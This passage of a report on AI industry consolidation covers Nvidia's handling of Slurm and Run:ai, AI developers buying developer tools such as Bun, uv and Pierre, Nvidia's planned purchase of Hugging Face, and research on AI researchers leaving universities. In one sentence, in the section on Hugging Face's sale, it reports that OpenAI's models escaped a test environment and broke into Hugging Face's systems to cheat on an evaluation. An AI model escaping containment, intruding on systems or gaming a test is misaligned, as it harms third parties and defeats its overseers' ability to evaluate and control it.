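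Nvidia partly reversed this in May 2025, when it introduced a free license that doesn't include support. According to Nvidia, the license covers clusters of any size, including commercial ones, with up to eight accelerators per system. By then Nor-Tech had largely moved to other products.

Bright is a poor guide to Slurm's future price, because Bright's customers paid for licenses and had no right to fork the product. The complaint about performance is more relevant, because the GPL would not stop Nvidia from spending most of its engineers' time making Slurm run better on Nvidia chips.

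Run:ai is a more encouraging precedent. Its software divides GPUs among users and tasks on Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines. Nvidia bought the company at the end of 2024 and released the full platform as open source in October 2026, as Smith (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Hands Run:ai to the Open Source Community*. According to Nvidia (2026), outsiders can inspect the code, contribute to it and build their own products on it, and eight partner companies are building such products. Customers who had relied on Nvidia for the whole product gained the right to fork it.

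Nvidia had a commercial reason to be generous, since software that makes better use of its GPUs makes them more attractive to buy. One component lets several tasks share a GPU through Nvidia's CUDA platform. Nvidia gave up more control over another piece of software, a driver that lets Kubernetes assign GPUs to tasks, by donating it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a neutral organization. Nvidia described the donation as a move from control by one vendor to full community ownership. It could also donate Slurm if it wanted to make its pledge of neutrality harder to break.

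### What has happened to Slurm since the purchase

Nvidia has kept to the release schedule. Garey (2026) announced Slurm 26.05 on May 26, 2026, six months after the previous major version. Maintenance releases followed, and the notes for one, *github SchedMD/slurm slurm-26-05-2-1*, list routine fixes for crashes, a memory leak and jobs that failed to start. Slurm is still open source, and as of early December there appears to have been no license change or major fork since the sale.

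The new features in Slurm 26.05 do not suggest that Nvidia is favoring its own chips. Wickberg's *Slurm release candidate version 26.05.0rc1 is available for testing* includes faster scheduling of jobs that need only one machine, support for two more network layouts and a way for running jobs to give back memory they no longer need. None of these requires Nvidia chips. The memory feature also partly addresses a complaint by the computing specialist Hamza Mian, who said when Nvidia bought SchedMD that Slurm lacked basic functions, including scheduling by both memory and processor use. Mian hoped Nvidia would add them but thought it might limit them to its own GPUs, as The Stack reported in *NVIDIA schlurps Slurm, snaffles SchedMD*.

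Jacobsen's roadmap lists improvements for Slingshot, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) network that competes with Nvidia's InfiniBand. It also lists early support for NVLink, Nvidia's technology for connecting GPUs, in Slinky, the tools that connect Slurm to Kubernetes. It has no item specifically for AMD chips. But Jacobsen was speaking to users of HPE's Cray supercomputers, so a slide about HPE's network was to be expected, and a short presentation could easily leave out work on AMD.

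AMD's *Release Notes* (2026) document Slurm jobs on MI325X and MI355X chips in AMD's own test clusters in April 2026. Both chips were on sale before Nvidia bought SchedMD, so these jobs show that Nvidia did not break existing support, but they reveal little about support for new chips. Some features in Slurm 26.05 also come from plans SchedMD made before the acquisition.

An engineer who had worked extensively with Slurm told Cherney and Nellis that a better test would be to compare how quickly Nvidia adds support for AMD's new chips, due in late 2026, with how quickly it adds support for its own technology. Nobody appears to have published that comparison yet. Meanwhile, development has moved into new areas. In April, Jacobsen listed a new kind of plugin, for resources that several machines share, as a possible feature of the November version. Nvidia's *Integrating QPUs into Supercomputing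 Centers Using Slurm HRES Plugins* (2026) explains how to use such plugins to schedule work on quantum processors. This work supports the hope that Nvidia would invest in Slurm, though it doesn't show whether AMD's customers will benefit equally.

### Why AI developers are buying coding tools

Frontier developers have a different reason to buy open-source companies. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex need many of the same tools as human programmers. An agent reads a project's files, changes some of them, installs any missing packages, runs the program and uses the errors to decide what to change next. It may do this hundreds of times in one task, so a slow or unreliable tool can waste a lot of time and computing power.

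Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Bun is a runtime, a program that executes JavaScript code outside a web browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles a program's files. *The AI Land Grab Looks Familiar*, published by the programming education company Boot.dev, reports that Bun has over 7 million downloads a month. Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a Bun program, so a serious fault in Bun could break Claude Code for millions of people. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, promised that Bun would remain open source under the MIT license and that the same team would keep developing it in public.

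OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Astral, subject to regulatory approval. Astral's most important tool is uv, which installs the packages a Python program needs and keeps different projects' packages from conflicting. Astral also makes Ruff, which checks code for common mistakes and formats it, and ty, which finds places where a program uses the wrong kind of data. Codex can use all three to check its work quickly. OpenAI (2026) said it planned to support the open-source tools after the purchase and explore ways to make them work more smoothly with Codex. In Astral's announcement, its founder, Charlie Marsh, promised to "keep building in the open".

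In *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison doubted that this required a purchase, since a developer can tell an agent when to run Ruff or ty. OpenAI may have wanted Astral's engineers at least as much as its tools. Several of them are experts in Rust, the programming language used in part of Codex. If so, OpenAI might later move them to other work, which would harm the tools even if nobody intended it.

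Willison considered uv the most important of the tools. It was downloaded more than 126 million times in the month before the announcement. That figure far exceeds the number of users, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, but it shows how widely projects depend on uv. Willison worried that OpenAI might use uv as leverage against Anthropic. For instance, OpenAI could give Codex early access to new features, or delay fixing a problem that affected only Claude Code.

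OpenAI announced a third deal in November 2026, to acquire Pierre Computer Company. The Codex app already included two of Pierre's open-source libraries, Trees, which helps people navigate a project's files, and Diffs, which shows which lines have changed (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer*). These matter because a person supervising an agent may have to review a lot of code they did not write. Pierre also runs Code Storage, an online service where agents can save code and track its history with Git, the standard open-source tool for that job. One customer, the AI start-up Lovable, cut its code retrieval time by about 70%.

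OpenAI promised that Pierre's projects would remain open source and that it would contribute to them. It promised less about the Code Storage service. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026), customers can keep using Code Storage after the deal closes while OpenAI works to bring its features into Codex. OpenAI has not promised to keep the separate service running after that. Customers can move their code elsewhere, but they can't fork the service itself because it runs on somebody else's computers.

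### The case for a wealthy owner

Many important open-source projects are short of money, and a purchase can give the maintainers a steady salary for work that other companies use without paying. Anthropic also has a strong reason to keep Bun reliable, because Claude Code depends on it. Willison reported in March 2026 that Sumner's work had significantly improved Claude Code's performance since the purchase. Other Bun users can benefit from the improvements to Bun itself.

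Without OpenAI, Astral's tools would not necessarily have been neutral or securely funded. Astral had taken venture capital, and it could have run out of money or started charging. Python programmers had worried for years about one such company owning a tool they relied on. Armin Ronacher, whose earlier tool Rye Astral took over and effectively merged into uv, wrote in 2024 that even if the worst happened, uv was "very forkable" and the Python community would still be better off than before uv existed. After the OpenAI announcement, Astral's Douglas Creager similarly wrote that nobody could guarantee the company's future motives, but that the permissive license meant users could "fork and move on".

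Boot.dev expects these projects to stay open and considers neglect the greater danger. Bun might improve quickly where Claude Code benefits, while other users' requests wait. Those users would still be better off than if the project were abandoned, but worse off than if it were well funded and its maintainers answered to all users equally. They would find it hard to know which of these would have happened otherwise.

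Public reaction provides little evidence about which outcome is likely. Boot.dev used an Anthropic model to classify comments on Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers. The model rated 35% of comments on the Bun deal as negative, compared with 65% for Astral. An Anthropic model is not an ideal tool for rating opinions of Anthropic and its main competitor. Even if the ratings are accurate, they may mostly reflect how programmers felt about the two buyers.

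### When a fork works

Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems is a classic case of open-source projects faring badly under a new owner. Oracle agreed in 2009 to pay about $7.4 billion for Sun, which maintained the programming language Java, the MySQL database, the OpenSolaris operating system and the OpenOffice suite. Java's creator, James Gosling, resigned within months of the takeover. By 2017 Oracle had reportedly laid off much of the core team behind Solaris, the system on which OpenSolaris was based.

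Users of OpenOffice and MySQL could switch to forks. Members of the OpenOffice community set up The Document Foundation and started LibreOffice, which needed a new name because Oracle owned the old one. MySQL's original creator, Michael Widenius, led a fork called MariaDB. Both forks are still in use, and Oracle has continued to develop MySQL. The license made the forks legal, but each fork also needed programmers who already knew the code, were willing to leave, and had an organization to support them.

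Nvidia seems to have treated Run:ai much better than Oracle treated OpenSolaris, probably in large part because of what each buyer sells. Free software for managing GPUs helps Nvidia sell more of them, whereas Oracle had less to gain from a free operating system. By the same reasoning, Nvidia has good reason to keep Slurm excellent on its own chips, but much less reason to support AMD's chips quickly. OpenAI has good reason to improve uv for Codex, but less reason to fix a problem that affects only Claude Code.

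Large rivals can protect themselves against the worst of this. AMD could pay for a fork of Slurm, and Anthropic or Google could easily afford one of uv, so an owner that openly sabotaged these rivals would probably lose control of the project. A university laboratory can't afford a fork, so if its older or unusual hardware stops working well with Slurm, it can report the problem, try to fix it with its own staff, or wait for a better-funded user with the same problem to fix it.

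## What would Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face change?

People who dislike the new owner of Slurm or uv can copy the code and maintain it themselves. Hugging Face is harder to replace because it is useful largely because so many people publish and look for models there. It has been the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the site's download records. Nvidia would own the site where independent researchers usually find models they can study without a developer's permission.

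### What a researcher does on Hugging Face

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a method for catching errors in language models works on models from several developers. The researcher searches Hugging Face's site by task, size and license, and reads each candidate's model card, where its creator describes its training, uses and known weaknesses. One line of code with the model's name then downloads its files, and Transformers, an open-source library that Hugging Face maintains, assembles the model from them in memory. Developers structure their models differently, so without a shared library the researcher would need separate code for each design.

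The researcher can download test data in the same way and compare the model's results with benchmark scores on the site. If the laboratory's computers aren't powerful enough, Hugging Face or an outside computing company can run the model for a fee. The researcher can then upload an adapted model, the data and a small application for trying out the model, and anyone can check the work using the same files.

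Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Huang says it also hosts 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that over 200,000 companies use it. Many of the models are compressed or slightly adapted copies of others, so the total overstates their variety.

Hugging Face also employs people who maintain important tools. In early 2026 it took over ggml, the small company behind llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs compressed language models on laptops and other ordinary computers. Many people use llama.cpp on Apple or AMD chips, but its main developers will work for Nvidia if the sale goes through.

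### From refusing Nvidia's money to selling the company

Nvidia was already a small shareholder, having joined a 2023 funding round that valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion. The *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia offered in late 2025 to invest another $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion, and that Hugging Face refused. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) says the investment would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder. OODA Loop's *Why AI start-up Hugging Face turned down a $500mn Nvidia deal* says Hugging Face would not discuss the offer but said it did not want a single dominant investor that could sway its decisions. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has never confirmed the offer and said in September that press reports about the company's fundraising can be far from reality.

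On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. Shareholders would receive roughly $11.9 billion, and employees who stay would receive up to $1 billion in Nvidia equity, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters. Delangue, the other two founders and the entire staff plan to join Nvidia.

Delangue says Hugging Face initiated the deal and went to Nvidia first. Artificial Studio's *Nvidia bought Hugging Face and promised not to touch it. In writing* (2026) summarizes a television interview in which he said Hugging Face decided over the summer that open-source AI was at a turning point and needed more money, scale and visibility than it could provide alone. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, confirmed that there were other bidders. Delangue hopes to reach 100 million users within a few years and expects Nvidia's support to make that more likely.

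Two events that summer may have helped change the founders' minds. Huang and Delangue both signed an open letter urging the US government to support open models instead of restricting them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Delangue blamed engineering mistakes at Hugging Face for the breach, and said the company used Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model to respond because closed models could not do the job.

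None of this answers the objection Hugging Face raised in 2025, since a sole owner can influence decisions more easily than a minority shareholder can. The founders now trust Nvidia more, and Nvidia offered a much higher price. Hugging Face had revenue of about $150 million a year and said it was close to making a profit, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*. It could probably have survived independently, although it might not have been able to serve 100 million people, most of whom pay nothing.

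Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. At the end of October, Stan reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. As of early December, no authority appears to have announced a decision, and Hugging Face remains a separate company.

### What Nvidia has promised

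Huang made these commitments in the announcement:

- The site "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem".
- Users will pick their own models, programming frameworks, clouds and computing platforms, and the companies that run models for them.
- Nvidia compute "will not be required" for building on the site or deploying models through it.
- The site will go on supporting open-source and open-weight models "from every model builder".
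- People will still be able to develop and deploy models on more than one cloud and on more than one maker's chips.

Nvidia repeated some of this in a filing to the US securities regulator. According to Artificial Studio, the filing describes a commitment to keep the platform open in line with its existing practices, including letting people upload and download the models and datasets they choose and supporting other chipmakers. Nvidia could face penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, so it is a stronger assurance than a blog post. But AMD or a university could not enforce it as a contract, and Nvidia could change its policy some years later without making the original statement false.

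The promises rule out the most blatant abuses, such as banning a competitor's models or making everyone rent Nvidia chips. They do much less to limit the small choices that determine what people see and use first.

Nvidia would also decide how Hugging Face ranks models in search results. A researcher who searches its three million models will look at only the first page or two of results. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face and calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data. It could move its own models up the list while continuing to host everyone else's.

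Similarly, a model's page may offer sample code for running it, and a beginner will usually copy the first example. If that code works immediately on an Nvidia chip but needs changes on an AMD one, the developer can still choose either computing platform, as Huang promised, but choosing AMD takes more work.

Hugging Face can also influence where paying users run their models by choosing which computing companies to list first and which to use when a customer has no preference. Nolan notes that Nvidia has guaranteed some of its customers' computing deals and could use Hugging Face to find buyers for capacity that would otherwise sit idle. As early as 2023, Nvidia announced that Hugging Face would offer a service for training models on Nvidia's own cloud, and Huang described Nvidia computing as "just a click away" for Hugging Face's users. After the sale, Hugging Face would need Nvidia's agreement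 to make similar deals with Nvidia's competitors, which it was previously free to do.

Nvidia would also learn a lot about its customers and competitors. Forrester analyst Naveen Chhabra, quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, expects it to see which models, datasets and designs are gaining popularity weeks before the technology press does. Anyone can look up a model's total downloads, so the advantage would come from details that Hugging Face does not publish, such as which companies are downloading the model. Nvidia could use that information to prepare its chips for a promising new design, which would benefit the design's users, or to find out which customers are experimenting with a rival's hardware. Huang did not mention usage data in his announcement.

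It also doesn't specify how long the promises last. Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm raised the same kind of problem. Arm is a British company that licenses its chip designs to hundreds of competing firms. Nvidia agreed to buy it for $40 billion in 2020, and Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm complained to regulators because they depended on Arm being neutral. The deal collapsed in 2022.

### What it would cost to leave

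The model files themselves are easy to copy. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and most open-weight licenses allow people to share copies. CNCF (2026), the foundation for cloud software, calculates that a cluster of 200 machines would download 26 terabytes if each fetched its own copy of such a model. *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads* (Madduri, 2026) describes how Dragonfly, an open-source tool, avoids this by letting the machines pass pieces of a file to one another. Dragonfly can also fetch the original from more than one hub.

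Changing the address is slightly harder. Hugging Face's download library uses the company's own site by default, as noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out. One person can override this with a single setting. But, as with the name uv, many tutorials and scripts rely on the default, and their authors have often moved on to other work. If Hugging Face became slow or expensive, many old experiments would be harder to reproduce until somebody updated them.

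The Transformers library is open source, so users could fork it, but they would have to keep adding support for new model designs. Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, told Forlini that Transformers is "the gatekeeper for model releases". A laboratory that builds a model with an unusual design wants people to be able to load it with the code they already have. If the maintainers take three months to add support for the design, the laboratory can publish its own code, but fewer people will try the model.

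Hugging Face's audience is the hardest thing for another site to copy. Model creators earn nothing from downloads, which Hartford complains about, so the main reward for publishing there is that other people will find and use the work. A small laboratory that moved to a new site alone would lose most of its potential readers. Laboratories would lose little if they all moved together, but one of them has to go first. They can reduce the risk by publishing on both sites, which takes little extra work once automated.

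Several alternatives already work:

- ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, is usually considered the second-largest hub. CNCF counts over 10,000 models there, a tiny fraction of Hugging Face's total, though they include Alibaba's own Qwen models. Its servers work best for users in mainland China. Alibaba is also a frontier developer and sells cloud computing, so it has its own reasons to favor some models and customers.
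- hf-mirror is a volunteer project that gives developers in China faster access to models and datasets from Hugging Face, and it works with Hugging Face's official download tool. A mirror is useful if the original is slow or hard to reach, but it still depends on people publishing to the original.
- Hippius Hub is a small commercial rival. Hippius' *Hugging Face Alternatives* claims that existing code for downloading from and uploading to Hugging Face will work there unchanged.
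- CSGHub is software that lets an institution run its own private hub and copy in selected models from outside.

Charlie Dai, another Forrester analyst, suggests in ITPro's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers* that Nvidia's competitors may also invest more in independent model repositories. AMD or Amazon could easily afford the storage and programmers, but would find it harder to persuade researchers that a hub funded by either company is more neutral than one owned by Nvidia.

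### Why Nvidia gains by keeping the platform open

Techzine's *Nvidia buys Hugging Face* puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, so Nvidia presumably expects most of the benefit to come from the rest of its business. Even a proportionally small gain there could justify the price. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in one quarter, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models*. At that rate, a 1% increase would add about $3.8 billion a year. If 60% of that were profit, the purchase would pay for itself in under six years.

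A larger market for open models could easily provide that 1%. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted by Axios, estimates that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Several of them are designing their own chips. Open models give everybody else a reason to buy or rent hardware. If a hospital with $1 million to spend on AI pays for a closed model from Google, some of the money goes to Google's profits and much of the computing may happen on Google's chips. If it downloads a free model, it can spend nearly all of the $1 million on computing, most likely with Nvidia chips. Ellerbroek expects Nvidia to profit from cheaper models and cheaper cloud computing for the same reason.

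Nvidia also benefits from variety in model designs, because its GPUs can run almost any model. Techzine explains that if designs stopped changing, it would become worthwhile to build chips for one particular design, which could run it much faster and more efficiently than a GPU. Nvidia therefore has a reason to want researchers to keep inventing and sharing unusual models, even if its competitors make them. For anyone who worries that consolidation will narrow AI research, this is probably the biggest advantage of having Nvidia as the owner rather than a developer with its own favored design.

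Delangue goes further, arguing in Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* that the deal will spread power out. He says that companies selling access to closed models now hold most of the control over AI, and that a stronger Hugging Face would give them healthy competition. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, adds that Hugging Face can only grow if developers trust it and can run their models anywhere, so Nvidia is "incentivized and motivated" to keep it neutral. Delangue has a good point about models, but the deal would also give the dominant chipmaker more influence over which chips people use with them, and this influence could grow along with open models.

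### Why Nvidia gains by tilting it

Hartford thinks Hugging Face has always leaned toward Nvidia simply because most of its users have Nvidia chips. If Nvidia owned it, Hugging Face would also have a financial reason to do so. Hartford expects this to affect its decisions without any conspiracy, since a manager choosing which bugs to fix first would know that Nvidia owned the company.

Boitano's argument depends on users leaving if the platform favors Nvidia, and a mild bias might not drive many of them away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who use open models spend $100 billion a year on computing hardware, $80 billion of it on Nvidia's, and that subtle favoritism on Hugging Face raises Nvidia's share to 84%. Nvidia's revenue from these users would rise unless their total hardware spending fell by almost 5%. Spending seems unlikely to fall that much because a model takes an extra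 afternoon to set up on an AMD chip, although a small laboratory might well buy an Nvidia chip next to avoid the extra work.

Someone who left Hugging Face for ModelScope in protest might keep running the same models on the same Nvidia GPUs. In that case, Nvidia would lose some goodwill and some information about that person, but no chip sales. It would therefore have less incentive to stay neutral than to keep Hugging Face heavily used.

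The effect of a purchase depends partly on the buyer. Nolan mentions that the payments company Stripe recently bought OpenRouter, another neutral intermediary, for more than $7 billion. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models through a single account. Stripe would also learn which models are gaining customers, but it has less to gain than Nvidia from steering customers toward one of them because it does not sell chips or compete with the model developers.

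The two predictions are compatible because they concern different kinds of neutrality. Nvidia profits when more models are available, whoever made them, so its promise to host everyone's models looks fairly safe. It profits from helping other chipmakers only to the extent that users would otherwise leave the platform. The platform may therefore improve for researchers who already use Nvidia chips. Researchers with other hardware have more reason to worry, including those who depend on the several publicly funded supercomputers that run on AMD chips.

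### How outsiders could tell

Both predictions are consistent with Nvidia continuing to host models from Google and Alibaba. Good behavior in the first months will also be weak evidence, because an owner that planned to favor itself would have reason to wait until regulators and users were paying less attention.

As with Slurm, the speed of support for rival chips would be more informative. The Transformers code has a public history, so anyone can measure how soon after release new models run properly on AMD or Google chips compared with Nvidia's, before and after the sale. A widening gap would suggest favoritism toward Nvidia, particularly if outside programmers had offered working code for rival chips and the maintainers had delayed accepting it.

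Researchers could test for bias in routing by sending Hugging Face thousands of identical requests without choosing a computing provider. They would record which provider handles each request, how quickly and at what price. The platform would be favoring its owner if most of the requests went to a provider running Nvidia hardware when another provider charged less for equally fast service on different chips.

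For search ranking, *Economies of Open Intelligence* provides a baseline. It includes weekly downloads for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, totaling 2.2 billion. Researchers could compare how quickly Nvidia's models gain users after the deal with how quickly they did in this data. Faster growth would not prove that the ranking favors Nvidia, because Nvidia may be releasing better models. It would be more suspicious if the same models did not become more popular on ModelScope, or if they ranked above other models with more downloads and better benchmark scores. This test also requires Hugging Face to keep providing download data, which Nvidia has not promised.

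Nvidia could provide stronger evidence that it intends to stay neutral by giving up some control. It has already donated its driver for assigning GPUs to a neutral foundation, and it could do the same with Transformers and llama.cpp, or publish Hugging Face's search ranking rules and let outsiders audit them. Nvidia would lose little by taking these steps if it intends to stay neutral, but much more if it hopes to favor its own chips later.

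## How has competition for researchers changed where they work and what they publish?

Studying an open-weight model takes expertise, which most outside researchers acquired at a university. Frontier developers recruit from the same universities. Economists have recently tracked thousands of AI researchers between jobs to see who leaves, where they go and what they publish afterward. Their results only partly support the claim that consolidation leaves fewer independent experts. Between 2001 and about 2020, the share of U.S. AI researchers employed by universities fell sharply, but the number employed there roughly tripled.

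### From universities to companies

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked a large archive of academic papers to confidential US Census Bureau records of people's employers and pay. This let them follow 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, including those who had stopped publishing. Earlier studies mostly relied on the affiliations printed on papers, so they couldn't track researchers who joined a company and stopped publishing.

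The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" means any employer other than a university or college, so it includes hospitals and nonprofit laboratories as well as companies. The study counts people as AI researchers if they have published more in AI or a closely related field, such as computer vision, than in any other field. It therefore excludes engineers who build AI systems but have never published a paper.

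Akcigit and colleagues found that the number of AI researchers grew from about 3,500 to 22,500 in industry and from about 3,800 to 12,000 in academia over the period. These counts are too low because the team could match only 63% of author records to a person in the Census data, but the match rate barely changed over time, so the growth is probably real. The academic total includes a rising share of part-time teachers and PhD students on the university payroll, so the number of experienced professors may have grown much less.

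Most researchers who leave academia for industry are young. In 2021, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, up from 4.4% in 2010. Among older researchers, the rate rose from 0.8% to 1.1%. Famous departures by older researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton's move from the University of Toronto to Google in 2013, are therefore not typical.

After 2017, young researchers increasingly chose large, old firms, which Akcigit and colleagues define as those with at least 1,000 employees that are at least 20 years old. The yearly rate of moves to such firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moves to all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues link this to the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, which Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers improve with more data and compute, and large firms had plenty of both. The definition may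 also explain part of the rise. Google turned 20 in 2018, so moves to Google count as moves to an old firm only from then on. Meta, which dates from 2004, does not count as old at any point in the data. Among researchers over 40, moves to both kinds of employer increased, and the preference for large, old firms was much weaker.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses online professional profiles to trace the careers of about 150,000 people worldwide who had published at computer science conferences. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 61% were working in academia three years later, compared with 47% of those who finished in 2020. The share with a tenure-track job, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%, while the share working for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft rose from 5% to 11%. The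 shift was slightly larger among graduates of the top 50 departments, so universities were also losing people they might have hired.

### What companies pay

According to Akcigit and colleagues, an AI researcher at the top 1% mark in 2001 earned $595,000 a year in industry and $301,000 in academia (all figures are in 2015 dollars). By 2021, these had risen to $1.94 million and $392,000. The gap grew fivefold, to about $1.5 million a year, while the gap among scientists in all fields grew by only 75%. The data omit unexercised stock options and any later rise in the value of shares, so the actual gap at the top is probably wider.

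Three years after leaving universities for industry, AI researchers earned 63% more than comparable researchers who had moved from one university to another. Among scientists in general, the gap was 23%. A university might be able to match industry pay for a few people it badly wants to keep, but not for a whole department.

Some researchers take industry money without leaving academia. From 2001 to 2016, 9.9% of AI researchers whose main job was at a university also had a job outside academia, compared with 11.5% from 2017 to 2021. Both figures leave out people whom companies paid as outside consultants, a common arrangement for professors. The study does not break down these jobs by employer, so it is unclear how many were with frontier developers.

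Pay offers have risen greatly since 2021. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) described seven- and eight-figure offers from Meta. A license-and-hire deal can be worth even more to a start-up's founders. Very few people receive such offers, and many of them already work at an AI company. Moves between companies, such as from Google to Meta or from Groq to Nvidia, don't take researchers away from universities. But a young professor deciding whether to stay will have heard what colleagues in industry earn.

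### How a conference paper leads to a company job

Companies look for recruits among people who have published good work. Miserocchi and colleagues examined whether a publication itself leads to a job at one of the six big firms, or whether the people who publish would have been hired there anyway. They studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences, which is unusual because it makes public the papers it rejects, along with the referees' scores.

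Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much one group changed over a period and subtracts how much a second group changed over the same period. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the remainder is the effect of what happened only to the first group, which in this case was having a paper accepted.

The sample was almost 18,000 authors who submitted to ICLR for the first time and were not working at any of the six firms the year before. The share working at one of these firms rose after the conference by about 4.5 percentage points among rejected authors and about 7 points among accepted authors. The simplest estimate of the effect of acceptance is the difference, 2.4 points.

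But the accepted authors had also written better papers, which referees scored 6.5 on average, compared to 4.4 for the rejected papers. They might have received more job offers even if ICLR had turned them down. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to rejected authors who closely resembled the accepted ones in their referees' scores, age, education, earlier publications and previous jobs. In this comparison, acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points after two or three years. The researchers summarize the effect as 2 to 6 points.

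The comparison is reasonable because luck strongly affects whether borderline papers are accepted. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had some papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second group of reviewers rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. But even after the weighting, the rejected papers scored about 0.4 points lower on average, so differences in quality may still explain part of the estimated effect.

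Acceptance had the largest effect on students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a PhD). It raised their chance of working at one of the six firms within three years by more than 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for other academics. Among students and postdocs, an accepted paper led men to jobs at the firms. For women, it had no lasting effect on moves to the firms but raised the chance of a tenure-track job by about 7 points one to two years later.

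Universities train researchers and encourage them to publish, and the publications help companies decide whom to hire. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor the ICLR conference, which includes a booth where they can meet the authors. Some of the students they hire never wanted to become professors, so hiring them is not a loss to academia.

### What researchers publish after they leave

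Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who moved from a university to industry with others of the same age and field who moved between universities. Changing jobs disrupts anyone's research, so this comparison is fairer than one with researchers who stayed put. Relative to the comparison group, those who went to industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year and obtaining 530% more patents three years after the move.

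The 530% increase in patents is small in absolute terms. Before they moved, these researchers averaged 2.1 papers and 0.06 patents a year, or one patent every seventeen years. A 65% drop therefore removes about 1.4 papers a year, while a 530% increase adds about 0.3 patents. The patent estimate is also imprecise, and the true figure after the move could be anywhere from about two to eighteen times the original level. Patents clearly did not replace most of the missing papers. Some of the research presumably went into products or internal reports, and some may not have happened because the researchers had other work to do.

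These results describe only people who stayed in industry for at least four years, so somebody who spent a year at Google and then went back to teaching would not be in the sample.

Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar drop using different data. They compared people who moved to one of the six big firms with people who moved into a tenure-track job, and counted their papers at 89 computer science conferences. By the fifth year, those at the firms were publishing 57% less than they would have if their output had followed the other group's trend. Their AI papers were down 46% and their other computer science papers were down 65%.

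The fifth-year shortfall was 0.099 AI papers and 0.183 other computer science papers per person per year. Multiplying these figures by the number of people who moved gives an estimate of about 1,050 AI papers and 1,980 other computer science papers that the public is missing each year. These totals imply that around 10,700 people moved.

Miserocchi and colleagues urge caution about this estimate. People hoping for a job at a big firm may publish as much as they can just beforehand. If so, their output would have fallen wherever they went, and the estimate is too high. But the people who joined the firms had been increasing their output faster than the future professors, and if they would have kept doing so at a university, the estimate is too low.

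There are other reasons to suspect that the total of about 3,000 missing papers is too high. The calculation adds up papers author by author, so a paper that two people who moved would have written together counts twice. Co-authorship is the norm in this field, and the ICLR submissions had around five authors each. The calculation also assumes that all 10,700 people could have had tenure-track jobs, but universities might not have had nearly that many openings. On the other hand, it leaves out everyone who joined OpenAI, Anthropic or a smaller company, which lowers the total. The figure is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

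The decline was smallest for research on language and among the largest for databases, human-computer interaction, security and robotics. Miserocchi and colleagues are particularly concerned about security and robotics because outside researchers in these fields can check whether the systems companies sell are safe.

### Whether the remaining papers are better or worse

Researchers who join one of the six big firms publish fewer papers, but they become slightly more likely to produce highly cited AI work, which is one measure of quality. Before the move, a researcher had a 0.8% chance in any given year of producing AI work that ranked among the most-cited tenth. Five years after the move, the chance was 0.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, an increase of about half. For the rest of computer science, it was 0.4 points lower, from a starting point of 1.5%. The chance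 of publishing anything that other people cited fell by about 11 points, from 26%.

Citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Many people cite a paper from Google because they use the model it describes, or simply because they have heard of it. The citation advantage may also fade. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), a study of moves between academia and industry, found only a temporary rise in citations after a researcher joined a company.

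According to Akcigit and colleagues, a later paper by Jurowetzki and other colleagues, *Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers* (2025), found that researchers produce less novel work after moving to industry. Companies may have made these researchers less inventive, which would be worrying, or they may be keeping the most original ideas secret while letting staff publish modest improvements, as they have good reason to do. Studies of novelty can't distinguish between these explanations because they examine only published work. Outsiders lose access to new ideas either way, but under the second explanation the ideas still exist.

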